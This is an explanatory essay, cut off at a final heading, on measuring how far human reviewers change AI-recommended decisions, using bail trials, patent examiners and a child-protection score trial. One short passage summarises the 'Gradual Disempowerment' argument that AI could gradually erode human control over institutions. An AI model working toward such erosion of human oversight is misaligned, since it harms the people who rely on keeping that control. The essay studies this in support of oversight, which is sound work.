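# Random assignment of reviewers and AI advice as a way to keep human influence on decisions measurable

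## Why a reviewer's influence is hard to see, and what random assignment shows

Many organizations now use software to recommend what to do about a case, and a person makes or confirms the decision. A judge gets a risk score before deciding on bail, a loan officer gets a credit recommendation, a caseworker gets a flag on a file. That person is the reviewer, and a decision that departs from a recommendation the reviewer has seen is an override. People who defend such arrangements usually argue that the reviewer looked at the case and could have decided otherwise. Whether the reviewer changes any decisions is an empirical question, and an office's ordinary records are poorly suited to answering it.

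A reviewer who agrees with an AI system on 95 of every 100 cases may be reading each file, forming her own view and reaching the same conclusion as the AI. She may be glancing at the recommendation and accepting it. Or she may be reading the file carefully after seeing the recommendation, so that evidence supporting it seems stronger than it otherwise would. All three leave the same entry in the log. The five overrides don't reveal how she works either, since a careless reviewer can override five cases in a hundred as easily as a careful one.

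Reviewers in two offices can agree with an AI system equally often even if its advice influences them very differently. Suppose two licensing offices, one in the north of a country and one in the south, use the same system, and reviewers in both agree with it 95% of the time. The management then orders a silent run on a randomly chosen half of the cases, in which the system stores its recommendation but the reviewer doesn't see it. On those cases, the northern reviewers still reach the AI's answer 94% of the time, but the southern reviewers do so only 70% of the time. Showing the advice therefore changes about 1 decision in 100 in the north and about 25 in 100 in the south. These are net figures, so the advice changes somewhat more decisions if it also pushes a few reviewers away from the AI's answer. A hundred cases in each half would be enough to detect the southern gap, but even with a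 thousand in each half, the one-point northern gap could easily be due to chance.

The same numbers also show how often reviewers drop a disagreement with the AI after seeing its advice. In the north, reviewers working alone disagree with the AI on 6 cases in 100, and when they see the advice they adopt the AI's answer on one of the six. In the south, they disagree on 30 and adopt the AI's answer on 25 of them. Both offices therefore report 95% agreement with the AI. Now suppose a software update makes the AI wrong on ten more cases in every hundred, all of which a reviewer working alone would catch. If reviewers treat the new disagreements as they treated the old ones, the northern office catches about eight of the ten and the southern office fewer than two.

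### Influence and contribution

Human influence is how much decisions would differ without the person's judgement. If the two offices dismissed their reviewers and let the AI's recommendations take effect, five decisions in a hundred would change in each office. By this crude measure, human influence is the same in both. But the count holds only for the current AI and the current cases. It leaves out what the reviewers would do if either changed, which is a large part of the reason for having them.

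Human contribution is how much better or worse the results are because of human influence. The example doesn't measure this. Of the 25 decisions that the advice changes in the south, the AI may have been right on 20 and the reviewers on 5, in which case the office gains 15 correct decisions per hundred by showing the advice. If the numbers were reversed, it would lose 15. The northern reviewers, who rarely change their decisions, may be excellent judges of a licence application or merely stubborn, so a great deal of human influence can also make an office's results worse.

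One reason to measure human influence on decisions, as well as their results, is a worry about the long run. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that incremental improvements in AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover. On their account, as AI replaces human labour and thinking, it weakens both explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, and the implicit control people have because institutions need them to function. Officials can keep their formal authority and go on signing decisions throughout, so the paper calls for ways of measuring human influence that would make its loss noticeable. The argument has critics, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios commonly assume uninterrupted progress in AI. One can want the measurement without accepting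 the whole scenario, but it is hard to get. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for disempowerment among private users in 1.5 million conversations with the Claude assistant, and found severe "disempowerment potential" in fewer than one in a thousand. The study rated potential because a transcript often doesn't show what the user valued or did afterwards. An office's decision log leaves out much the same information.

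### The refused loan

Outcomes are an incomplete measure of a reviewer's contribution because the decision itself determines which outcomes anyone can later observe. This is called the problem of selective labels. A bank, for example, learns whether an applicant would repay a loan only if the loan officer approves it. If the AI recommends lending and she refuses, nobody will find out who was right. If she lends against the AI's advice, the bank will find out within a few years. The bank can therefore grade her overrides only when she lends, and a scorecard based on those cases will be misleading.

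Bail decisions have the same problem. When a judge detains a defendant, nobody can observe whether that defendant would have missed a court date or committed a new offence if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States, where a risk score came with a recommendation to release or detain. The judges overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm would have released, and released 54% of those it would have detained. The raw outcomes show little about how many judges do worse than the algorithm. Under the extreme assumptions that none or all of the detained defendants would have misbehaved, the share could be anywhere between 0% and 98%.

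### What chance does to a pile of cases

Narrowing that range depends on how cases reach judges. Suppose one loan officer refuses twice as many applicants as another. If a manager assigns the files, the difference may not show that the first officer is stricter, because a sensible manager gives the doubtful applications to the officer who is best at judging them, and that officer will then look harsh. Statistical adjustment can account only for what was recorded, and not for the hesitation in an applicant's voice that made the manager choose one officer over the other.

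If the files are instead assigned at random, each officer's pile has about the same share of thin files, applicants who lie, applicants about to lose their jobs, and everything else that matters to repayment, including what nobody recorded or thought of. The piles are alike on average, even if no two files match, because nothing about a file affects which officer gets it. If one officer still refuses twice as many applicants as the other, the cause is either the officers or chance. We can calculate how large a difference in refusal rates chance is likely to produce, and that difference shrinks as the piles grow.

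### Courts and patent offices

Courts have long assigned cases more or less at random, though not as an experiment. Samaha (2009), in *Randomization in Adjudication*, estimates that American courts randomly assign cases hundreds of thousands of times a year. The federal trial court in Manhattan, which had 28 judgeships and over 17,000 new filings in 2007, requires its clerk to assign cases at random, in public view, so that each active judge gets as close to the same number as possible. In immigration courts, a computer assigns cases to the available judges in rotation. Rotation isn't strictly random, but it serves the purpose as long as nobody can time a case to reach a particular judge.

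Samaha found no general history of how random assignment of judges arose. The apparent reasons for it are to even out workloads and to prevent favouritism. Louisiana's supreme court recommended it after growing concerned that prosecutors could in effect choose their judge in felony cases. The resulting natural experiment is a by-product, though Samaha counts it among the arguments for such lotteries.

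The United States Patent and Trademark Office assigns examiners in a way that is less strictly random. Each application goes to an art unit, a team of examiners who share a field of technology, and a supervisor there picks the examiner. Lemley and Sampat (2012), in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, followed nearly 10,000 applications filed in January 2001, of which 72% became patents by June 2008. More experienced examiners cited less prior art (the earlier inventions and publications that might defeat a claim) and granted more patents. The supervisors they interviewed said they chose examiners mainly by familiarity with the technology and by workload, not by how deserving an application looked. Some supervisors assigned applications more or less at random within a subclass of technology, and others gave the oldest waiting application to whoever had just finished one.

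The assignment of patent applications to examiners was close enough to random that economists used it to study what a patent does for a firm or for later research. Inventions that win patents differ in other ways from those that don't, so comparing them directly is of little use. But some examiners grant patents far more readily than others. If applications reach lenient and strict examiners by chance, the two groups of applications differ only in how likely they were to get a patent, and later differences between them can be traced to the patent itself. Several papers adopted variants of this design.

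*Patent Examiner Specialization* (Righi and Simcoe, 2018) tested whether the matching was random, using 2.7 million applications and 12,338 examiners, and found that it was not. Examiners specialized within their art units, more so in chemistry, biotechnology, mechanical engineering and semiconductors than in computing, and the more specialized ones granted fewer patents. An examiner who seems strict might therefore be strict, or might receive a kind of application that fails more often. Righi and Simcoe found no sign that supervisors steered the broadest or most important applications to chosen examiners, and specialization by technology explained most of the pattern. Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams, who proposed the design, conceded in a reply on the patent-law blog Written Description (2017) that formal tests of random assignment usually fail. They added that random assignment is sufficient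 for their method but not necessary, because the method requires only that whatever guides the supervisor's choice have no independent connection with the outcome under study. That is a fair answer, but it replaces a fact about procedure with an assumption that researchers must defend each time they use the method. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s Increased Automation of Patent Assignments is Good* (2022), relying on a vendor's prediction tool, reported that the office has since automated more of the first step, the choice of art unit.

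Courts also depart from random assignment, and Samaha lists many of the ways. Judges recuse themselves and take all the cases related to one they already have. In the Manhattan court, the chief judge may move a case between judges if they consent. Nineteen states let a party strike the first judge assigned. Lawyers have filed the same complaint several times and dropped the copies that went to unsympathetic judges. Samaha also cites a survey of the federal appeals courts in 2000, which found that every circuit claimed to assign cases at random but that they also permitted significant discretion. Court data can still be useful, but the claim that cases were randomly assigned needs to be checked against the characteristics of the cases each judge received.

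### What the bail judges added

Angelova and colleagues made that check. The court they studied runs day and night, with a core group of judges on daytime shifts and others covering nights and weekends, so the judges don't all see the same mix of defendants. But among people arrested at the same time and place, the assignment of judges was unrelated to anything in the data. That was enough to measure what the judges' discretion adds.

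They start from a comparison at equal leniency. A judge who releases more people will see more misconduct even if she is a fine judge of risk, so it would be unfair to set her against an algorithm that releases fewer. For each judge they take the rate of misconduct among the defendants she released, M(judge), and subtract the rate that would have resulted if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants, lowest scores first:

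difference = M(judge) − M(algorithm at the judge's release rate)

A positive difference means that a judge's discretion made her decisions less accurate. The difference is zero for a judge who overrides the algorithm only because she prefers a different release rate, and who otherwise ranks defendants as the algorithm does.

The selective labels problem affects the second term, because judges detained some of the people whom the algorithm would have released. Since chance assignment gave the judges comparable defendants, the true average risk among defendants below a given cutoff on the risk score is the same for every judge. In an invented example, judges who release 80% of this group see misconduct among 14% of those they release, judges who release 90% see 16%, and judges who release 95% see 17%. Extending the line to a 100% release rate gives 18%, which estimates the risk of the whole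 group, including the people whom real judges detained. Repeating this for many cutoffs gives an algorithmic benchmark at every release rate.

Measured this way, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, their discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of the mean. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than chance. The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, though they overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They seem to have done better because they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones gave more to demographic factors such as race.

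The result rests on two assumptions. The first is that the line can sensibly be extended to 100%, which is more plausible because many judges release nearly everyone at most cutoffs, so the extension is short. The second is that the judge's only task is to prevent misconduct. That is the law in that city, but it would be false of sentencing and of most benefit decisions. The estimates for individual judges are also too imprecise to identify the 10%, so a court could not use them as they stand to decide which judges to trust with overrides.

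The judges illustrate the difference between influence and contribution. Their influence was large, since they overrode the algorithm in almost one case in five, but most of them made matters worse on the study's measure. Lemley and Sampat's findings on patent examiners call for the same caution, because differences between reviewers are evidence that people affect decisions, not that they decide well. Veteran examiners grant more patents than newcomers, so it matters who gets the application, but this doesn't show which group is right, or whether either is.

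Reviewers can also have considerable influence without differing from one another, if they all depart from the AI's advice in the same cases. So if an office's reviewers decide more alike after it brings in an AI system, that could mean they are becoming more consistent or that they are leaving the decisions to the AI.

### Leaving something to chance on purpose

Few organizations have even accidentally random assignments to study. Most send a case to whoever knows the subject, covers the region or is available. They have good reason to, because random assignment ignores what the manager knows about who is good at what. Samaha remarks that practising lawyers don't normally get their paid work at random. He cites a public defender's office that did assign cases by chance, and notes that the large majority of fifty other offices surveyed did not. Even courts sometimes assign cases by region.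 North Dakota's federal court, with two active judges and a large area to cover, reportedly gave each of them a territory.

An organization that wants to know how its reviewers affect decisions has to introduce randomness itself, and there are three main ways to do so. Most organizations that have tried one wanted to evaluate a tool or a rule, or to catch fraud, rather than track human influence over the years, so their results often need some reinterpretation to show that influence.

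**Random routing** assigns cases to reviewers by chance, within limits of skill and workload. A tax office can reserve its hardest corporate files for reviewers trained to read them and still assign those files at random among the trained reviewers who have time. Random routing shows whether it matters which reviewer gets a case. If it hardly matters, routing can't show why, since the reviewers may share a sound standard or may all be following the AI.

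**Randomized withholding** measures how much the AI's advice changes decisions by hiding it in randomly chosen cases or from randomly chosen reviewers, as in the silent run at the two licensing offices and a trial with bail judges in Dane County, Wisconsin. Data from ordinary practice can sometimes be used instead. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others, and found that a recommendation of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The bail study above could not have produced that number by comparing judges with the algorithm, because every judge in it had seen the score. Withholding is also subject to spillover, in which a reviewer who sees the advice in some cases decides later ones differently even with the advice hidden. The cases without advice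 then no longer show what she would do on her own. Withholding also doesn't show whether the decisions that changed were better with or without the advice.

An **audit holdout** is a random share of cases set aside for independent human review, regardless of the AI's advice. Offices usually recheck cases that seem suspicious or where the reviewer and the AI disagreed, so they never learn about the errors on which the two agreed. A random share includes cases of agreement in proportion to their number, so it shows how often an independent person would decide differently from the AI across the whole caseload. It can't measure what the everyday reviewer adds, because the auditor is a different person working without the usual queue. It also can't show whether a refused applicant would have repaid a loan, even if the auditor would have approved it, unless the bank then lends the money.

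## Bail hearings in Dane County: hiding a risk score from the judge

In the bail court that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied, judges saw a risk score in every case, so there were no hearings without a score for comparison. Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a trial between 2017 and 2019 that included both kinds. Its clerks gave the judge a risk score in about half of the bail hearings and withheld it in the rest. The county wanted to know whether the score was worth using, but the trial's data can also be used to track the judges' influence, because they show how far the score moved decisions and whether the decisions got detectably better.

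### The hearing and the score

A person who stays in custody after an arrest in Dane County appears before a judicial officer, normally within about two days. The county calls this officer a commissioner, though most of the research says "judge". The judge chooses between a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court, and cash bail, which the person must deposit before being released. This choice doesn't fully determine who stays in jail, because some people pay the bail and leave, while others get a signature bond but stay because immigration officials or another authority have asked the jail to hold them.

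The score is the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA. Arnold Ventures, a foundation, paid researchers to build it from past court records, and they finished in 2013. The PSA adds up weighted points for nine factors, mainly earlier convictions and missed court dates. The factors include age but not race or gender. The PSA gives two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk that the person will miss a court date and one for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime.

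A second step, the Decision Making Framework, turns these numbers into a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail, which the judge is free to ignore. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* that the scoring is identical everywhere, but each jurisdiction can have its own framework, reflecting its laws, policies and resources. Local choices therefore partly determine how often the tool recommends cash bail.

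### Odd and even case numbers

The county's justice council adopted the PSA in 2017, partly out of concern about racial disparities, and agreed to a trial with the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), published in a Royal Statistical Society journal in 2023, describes the procedure. A court clerk numbered cases in order of arrival. Staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. Only the clerk knew which number was coming next, so a prosecutor couldn't time a charge to get an even one. Like the rotation of cases in immigration courts, this isn't strictly random, but the recorded characteristics of the two groups were comparable.

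In both groups the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Defence lawyers sometimes added how long the person had lived in the area and whether they had work or family there, and prosecutors sometimes added details of the arrest or of past crimes. In the even-numbered cases the judge also had the printout, which gave the scores, the recommendation, and the age and criminal history used to produce them. In the odd-numbered cases the scores were calculated but not shown to the judge.

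The trial therefore measured the effect of the whole printout. A judge might have changed a decision because of the recommendation, or because the printout listed a conviction that nobody had mentioned. The prosecuting and defence lawyers also got the printout, according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the final results. Part of the effect may therefore have come through their arguments.

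The county randomized cases for about 30 months and collected two years of follow-up on each. The statistical papers use the first 12 months of cases, with 12 months of follow-up. Greiner and colleagues counted 2,262 arrests in that period. Imai and colleagues kept only the first hearing for each person, which left 1,891 cases, 948 with the score shown and 943 with it hidden.

### Computing a change in errors that nobody can see

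A drop in crime wouldn't be enough to show that the score improves decisions, because a judge can reduce crime by imposing cash bail on everyone. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, set out a way to count both kinds of mistake. They describe each case with three variables:

- Z is 1 if the judge saw the recommendation and 0 if not.
- D is the decision, 1 for cash bail and 0 for a signature bond.
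- Y is 1 if the person went on to do what the court wants to prevent, such as committing a new crime, and 0 if not.

Whether a decision was right depends on Y(0), which is what the person would do if released on a signature bond. One kind of error is a signature bond for someone who then offends. The other is cash bail for someone who wouldn't have offended on a signature bond. The total is

total error = wrongful releases + ℓ × wrongful bail decisions

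where ℓ is how bad the second error is compared with the first. If ℓ is 1, the two are equally bad.

The court sees Y(0) only for people who received a signature bond, which is the selective labels problem again. It can therefore easily count wrongful releases but cannot observe which of its bail decisions were wrongful.

The method needs three assumptions. The first is random assignment. The second is overlap, which means every case had some chance of landing in either group. Here that chance was one half. The third is single-blinding, which means showing the score can affect the defendant's later behavior only by changing the judge's decision. The method makes no assumptions about how the judge decides, which matters because the judge hears things at the hearing that no dataset contains.

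Suppose a court runs such a trial and gets the following results per 1,000 cases. To keep the example simple, cash bail here always means detention.

| Per 1,000 cases | Score shown | Score hidden | Change when shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 720 | −20 |
| Released, and offend | 140 | 150 | −10 |
| Released, and don't offend | 560 | 570 | −10 |
| Detained, but wouldn't have offended | N − 560 | N − 570 | +10 |

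N is the number of people per thousand who wouldn't offend if released. Nobody knows N, because it includes people in detention. But chance decided who went into which group, so N is the same in both, apart from sampling error. Each of these N people is either free or in detention. If the judge releases 10 fewer of them when the score is shown, the judge must be detaining 10 more. N drops out of the subtraction:

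(N − 560) − (N − 570) = 570 − 560 = 10

Showing the score therefore prevents 10 wrongful releases and causes 10 wrongful detentions, and with ℓ = 1 the total error is unchanged. (The journal version of the paper has a sign the wrong way round in the running text at this step, but its theorem is correct.)

The total error remains unknown. In this example, N could be anywhere from 570, if everyone detained in the hidden group would have offended, to 850, if none of them would have. The judge could therefore be making anywhere from 150 to 430 errors per thousand cases. N is the same with the score as without it, whatever its value.

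The answer also depends on ℓ, which can't be estimated from data. If we consider a wrongful detention twice as bad as a wrongful release, the score made matters worse in this example, by the equivalent of 10 wrongful releases per thousand cases. If we consider it half as bad, the score helped, by the equivalent of 5.

### How far the score moved the judge

The judge's decision differed from the score's recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the score was hidden and in 24.5% when it was shown. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate the difference at 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0, which gives a 95% interval of about 1.7 to 9.5 points.

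Without seeing the recommendation, the judge disagreed with it in about 30 of every 100 cases. Seeing it reduced that number by fewer than 6, on balance, or about one in five disagreements, which is close to the rate at the northern licensing office in the earlier example. If the county had removed the judge and followed the recommendations, about a quarter of the decisions would have changed. This evidence suggests that the judge had considerable influence and that the score reduced it only a little.

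The judge imposed cash bail in about a quarter of cases in both groups, so the court's bail rate wouldn't have shown any of this. The score affected who got cash bail much more than how many people got it. Greiner and colleagues also found that bail types and amounts varied less when the judge had the printout, and they call this effect strong. The comparison with cases where the score was hidden shows that the printout caused it.

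Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in either kind of error. They show their intervals in charts, but the counts in Imai and colleagues' paper are enough for a simpler version of the calculation, with a new crime as the outcome.

| | Score hidden | Score shown | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision differs from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% | −5.6 (−9.5 to −1.7) |
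| Cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% | +0.4 (−3.5 to +4.3) |
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% | −1.1 (−4.8 to +2.7) |
| Cash bail, but no new crime if released on signature | unknown | unknown | −0.7 (−5.2 to +3.8) |
| Total error, with ℓ = 1 | unknown | unknown | −1.7 (−9.0 to +5.5) |

The 2025 paper's estimates differ somewhat because it uses slightly updated data and adjusts for the characteristics of the cases. It describes them as "relatively precise". The simple intervals are still wide for choosing a policy, since they allow for the score preventing as many as 90 mistakes per 1,000 hearings or causing as many as 55. The early data therefore don't show an improvement, though a useful one is still possible.

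Danser and colleagues report similar results for the full 30 months of cases, with statistically significant but modest shifts towards the recommendations. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, for example, 45% got a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it wasn't. But outcomes differed little. New crimes followed in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without, and the summary reports no significant difference in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. In their early analysis, Imai and colleagues had found evidence, which they called only suggestive, that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores.

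Danser and colleagues offer two explanations as best guesses. The first is that the PSA was poor at separating high-risk people from low-risk ones in Dane County, where people with quite different scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. The second is that bail hardly deters anyone. They estimate that only about 5% of the people arrested would behave differently depending on the bail decision.

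If the second explanation is right, it also changes what the error counts mean. The method treats cash bail as the correct decision for anyone who would offend on a signature bond, even someone who would also offend after paying bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Imai and colleagues had tried to avoid it by separating people whose offences bail would prevent from people who would offend regardless, but that requires stronger assumptions. If cash bail makes little difference to what people do, a judge can have a great deal of influence over who gets it and still contribute little to public safety.

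### The judge against the score alone

The trial had no group in which decisions followed the score alone, so the cancellation doesn't work when comparing the judge with the score. The judge and the score make the same errors wherever they agree, so any difference in their errors comes from the cases where they disagree.

In the invented court, suppose that the judge, working without the score, released 200 people for whom it recommended detention, and 60 of them offended. The judge was wrong about those 60 and the score would have been wrong about the other 140, so the score makes 80 more errors on these cases. Suppose the judge also detained 90 people whom the score would have released. The data don't show how many of those 90 would have offended, so across both groups the score could make anywhere from 10 fewer errors than the judge, if none would have, to 170 more, if all would have.

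The cases in which the judge saw the score narrow the range. The score would recommend release for the same number of people in both groups, say 610 per thousand. Without the score, the judge released 520 of them, and 430 stayed out of trouble. Suppose that with the score the judge released 540, and 455 stayed out of trouble. Since the groups are alike, at least 455 of the 610 in the hidden group would also have stayed out of trouble if released. That includes at least 25 of the 90 whom the judge detained, so the top of the range falls from 170 to 120. If the judge had released everyone the score recommended releasing, the trial would give an exact figure instead of a range.

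When Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed the Dane County data, they found that the score alone produced substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. The difference in wrongful releases was generally not significant. They conclude that the judge is preferable if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a new crime. Below that ratio, the data don't show which is better. They found no ratio between 0.01 and 100 at which the score was clearly better.

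The paper's abstract says more simply that replacing the judge with the score gives worse performance. That claim is too strong for someone who considers the two errors equally bad, at least for new crimes across all cases. In the preprint of the same paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) give a much lower threshold of 0.35 for new violent crimes. But only about 5% of the people in the data were linked to a new violent crime, so almost any cash bail counts as an error on that measure, which tends to favor whoever imposes less of it.

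The score's poor results may be due more to where the county set the threshold for recommending cash bail than to how well the score ranks people. The tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, and the judge imposed it in about 25%. The Dane County comparison doesn't adjust for this difference. Angelova and colleagues did adjust for it, by comparing judges with an algorithm at the same release rate, and found that most judges did worse. A county that wanted fewer unnecessary bail decisions could have rewritten its framework to recommend cash bail less often. Both studies can be right, because Angelova and colleagues tested who ranks defendants better, while the Dane County study estimated what would happen if a particular set of recommendations took effect. The weak link between scores and missed court dates in Dane County suggests that the score also ranked defendants poorly.

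The same method can evaluate any algorithm whose recommendations can be computed for the old cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried it with Llama 3, an open language model. They told the model that it was a judge in Dane County, gave it the same inputs that the PSA uses, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did, in every subgroup they examined. This is weak evidence about language models in general, because Llama 3 is well behind current systems and didn't have the police officer's account or anything the lawyers said. A court could run a newer model on the same cases without another trial, but that wouldn't show how a judge would respond to its advice.

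Ben-Michael and colleagues also concluded that the judge should see the score only when both numerical scores were fairly high and the violence flag was on. This rule would have reduced the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing the score.

### One judge, and what the judge remembers

Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the two groups as cases before "the same human judge", with and without the recommendation. Differences between judges therefore can't distort the comparison, but the results in the papers describe essentially one person. The uncertainty intervals account for chance in which cases arrived, but not for the possibility that another judge would have adopted every recommendation or ignored them all. The bail judges in Angelova's study varied so much in the quality of their overrides that one judge can't represent the rest.

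The single-blinding assumption also may not hold. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), a county memo, records that defendants were told they were in the study and that lawyers on both sides received the printout in the group with scores. If a lawyer warned a client that the score had marked him as likely to miss court, and he made sure to turn up because of the warning, the analysis would wrongly attribute the improvement to the judge's decision. Nothing in the published results suggests that this happened often.

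Spillover is a harder problem, because the same judge alternated between cases with a printout and cases without. After some weeks of seeing which histories produced a 5 or a 6, the judge could have started to estimate the score unaided. Decisions in the hidden group would then have moved towards the recommendations too, and the difference of 5.6 points would understate the score's effect. The judge already had some experience with the tool when the trial began, because the county had started handing out scores about a month earlier.

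The papers assume there was no spillover. They use only each person's first case, which avoids hearings where the judge might remember the score from an earlier arrest. They also cite a test in the supplement to the paper by Imai and colleagues, whose result was consistent with no spillover. The accompanying software package, also called *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, includes a test for spillover and a calculation of the test's power, meaning its chance of detecting spillover that exists.

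A test for whether earlier printouts affected later decisions may have had little chance of finding an effect. It has to compare cases that happened to follow many printouts with cases that happened to follow few, and when half of all cases get a printout, most stretches of the docket contain a similar share. Gradual learning is even harder to detect, because a judge who has absorbed the score's logic over six months will apply it in every case, whether or not the last few files included a printout. To measure that, a court would need judges who had never seen the score, and the Dane County trial had none.

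### After the last odd-numbered case

On 20 December 2019, Colleen Clark-Bernhardt, a policy manager for the county, announced that from 3 January 2020 the clerks would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody. The trial had finished its planned period of about 30 months for assigning cases, but it had no results yet, so the decision can't have rested on them. Greiner and colleagues delivered their interim report the following August and warned that it was too early to draw conclusions. The summary of the final report, which found no effect on any of the outcomes the county had hoped to improve, is dated January 2024. By then the new default had been in place for four years.

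Stopping at 30 months was reasonable for an evaluation of the tool, but it removed the only way to tell how much the tool influenced the judge. After January 2020, the county could still count overrides, but it could no longer know how often the judge would have disagreed with the score without seeing it. If overrides had fallen from 24% to 10%, the judge might have been deferring more, the arrests might have become more clear-cut, or the recommendations might have moved closer to what the judge would have done anyway. The last was a real possibility, since the memo announced a review of the Decision Making Framework for 2020.

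Greiner and colleagues list several changes that the county made to its pretrial system before and during the trial, including faster first hearings, text-message reminders of court dates and more citations in place of arrests. Comparing the years before and after the score was introduced would have mixed the effects of these changes with the effect of the score. During the trial, the changes affected odd and even cases alike, so they couldn't bias the comparison between cases where the judge saw the score and cases where it was hidden.

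Keeping a small group of cases with the score hidden would have placed little burden on the county. At the early pace of about 2,260 arrests a year, withholding the score in one case in ten would have produced about 225 such cases a year. That is enough to estimate the gap between cases with and without the score to within about six percentage points each year. The county would have missed a drift of two or three points, but it would have noticed if the judge had begun to adopt most of the recommendations.

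## Child-protection offices: what social workers add to a risk score

Child-protection offices in the United States receive about four million calls a year about possible abuse or neglect. Staff often have only minutes to decide whether to send an investigator, based on the call and the office's records on the family. If they wrongly leave a family alone, a child may go on being hurt. An unnecessary investigation puts a family through an intrusive and sometimes traumatic inquiry and uses up a visit that another child needed.

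Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, report a randomized trial of a risk score at one such office, in a large Colorado county that they don't name. Teams of about five, drawn from a pool of about 170 workers, decided which reports to investigate. Three or four teams met each weekday morning to go through the latest reports. One member looked up the family's records while another took notes, and the team talked until everyone agreed. The teams sent an investigator in about 30% of cases. Many of the other families never learned that anyone had reported them.

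The score runs from 1 to 20 and predicts how likely a child is to enter foster care within two years. Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics in New Zealand fitted the model to about 500,000 past referrals. A score of 1 means a predicted chance below 0.5%, a score of 15 means 14%, and a score of 20 means 48%. Given a random child who later entered care and a random child who didn't, the model ranks the first higher about 76% of the time. Nearly all of its inputs are records that workers could look up themselves, mainly the household's past contact with the office. The model leaves out the new allegation, which often decides whether the law requires or allows an investigation. It also makes no recommendation, so unlike in Dane County, there are no overrides to count.

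### One assignment per family

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. The first time a family was reported, the system randomly assigned it to have its scores shown or hidden, and the family kept that assignment in any later reports. The tool still calculated scores for the hidden group. Because children in the trial appeared in 2.2 reports on average, a new draw for each report would eventually have exposed many children in the hidden group to the tool. Grimon and Mills tied the assignment to the mother because households in this population often split and re-form.

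For a small subset of children, a coding error made the odds of assignment depend on the number of siblings, and the analysis corrects for this. Changes in family structure also made the tool available for 80 children in the hidden group. The two groups were still alike on recorded characteristics.

Workers were free to ignore the tool. Their notes record a score in at least 73% of the cases where one was available, and teams may have looked at the score more often than that because note-takers sometimes forget to record it. Grimon and Mills compare everyone assigned to the tool with everyone assigned to go without it, whether or not the team looked at the score.

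### Injuries

They measured harm with statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after a child's first referral so that medical care prompted by the office's own visit wouldn't count. Injury admissions were 21% lower when the score was available. In an earlier version of the paper, whose main analysis covered only children referred in the trial's first year, the figure was 29%. The intervals here are calculated from the standard errors in the current version.

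| Hospital visits per 1,000 children | Score hidden | Change with score available (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| High-priority admissions | 543 | −69 (−153 to +15) |
| Injuries | 166 | −34 (−71 to +3) |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 137 | −16 (−49 to +17) |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 79 | −34 (−69 to +1) |
| Assault or self-harm | 15 | −5 (−12 to +2) |
| Maltreatment confirmed by a doctor | 12 | −2 (−9 to +5) |

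All six estimates are negative, but their intervals all include zero. For injuries, the interval runs from a 43% fall to a 2% rise. When Grimon and Mills combine the six outcomes into a single harm index, it falls by 0.050 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.099 to 0.001. They had registered the six outcomes in advance but not a way of combining them. Most other ways of combining them give similar results, and the weakest has a p-value of 0.10. The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell by more than half, but they hadn't registered that test either, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. A useful check comes from the 11% of children in the tool group whose scores were temporarily unavailable when the team tried to look. Their outcomes were about the same as those of the hidden group. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that the tool helped, but they give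 only a poor estimate of how much.

As in Dane County, spillover could have shrunk the measured effect, because the same workers handled both groups. Harm fell by similar amounts among children referred in each of the first three quarters of the trial, which suggests that workers learned little as it went on. It didn't fall among those referred in the last quarter, perhaps because there was little time left to observe hospital visits. The intervals for each quarter are too wide to show whether workers learned.

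The findings on disparities are less certain. In the hidden group, girls, Hispanic children and children from low-income families had significantly more harm than others, and Black children seemed to as well. These gaps were 50% to 80% smaller when the score was available, but none of the reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported that the reductions were jointly highly significant, but Grimon and Mills have since traced that result to a software error and withdrawn it. They also found that teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, while teams with the score investigated both at about the same rate. Only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 members, so the size of the change is very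 uncertain.

### Using a score without following it

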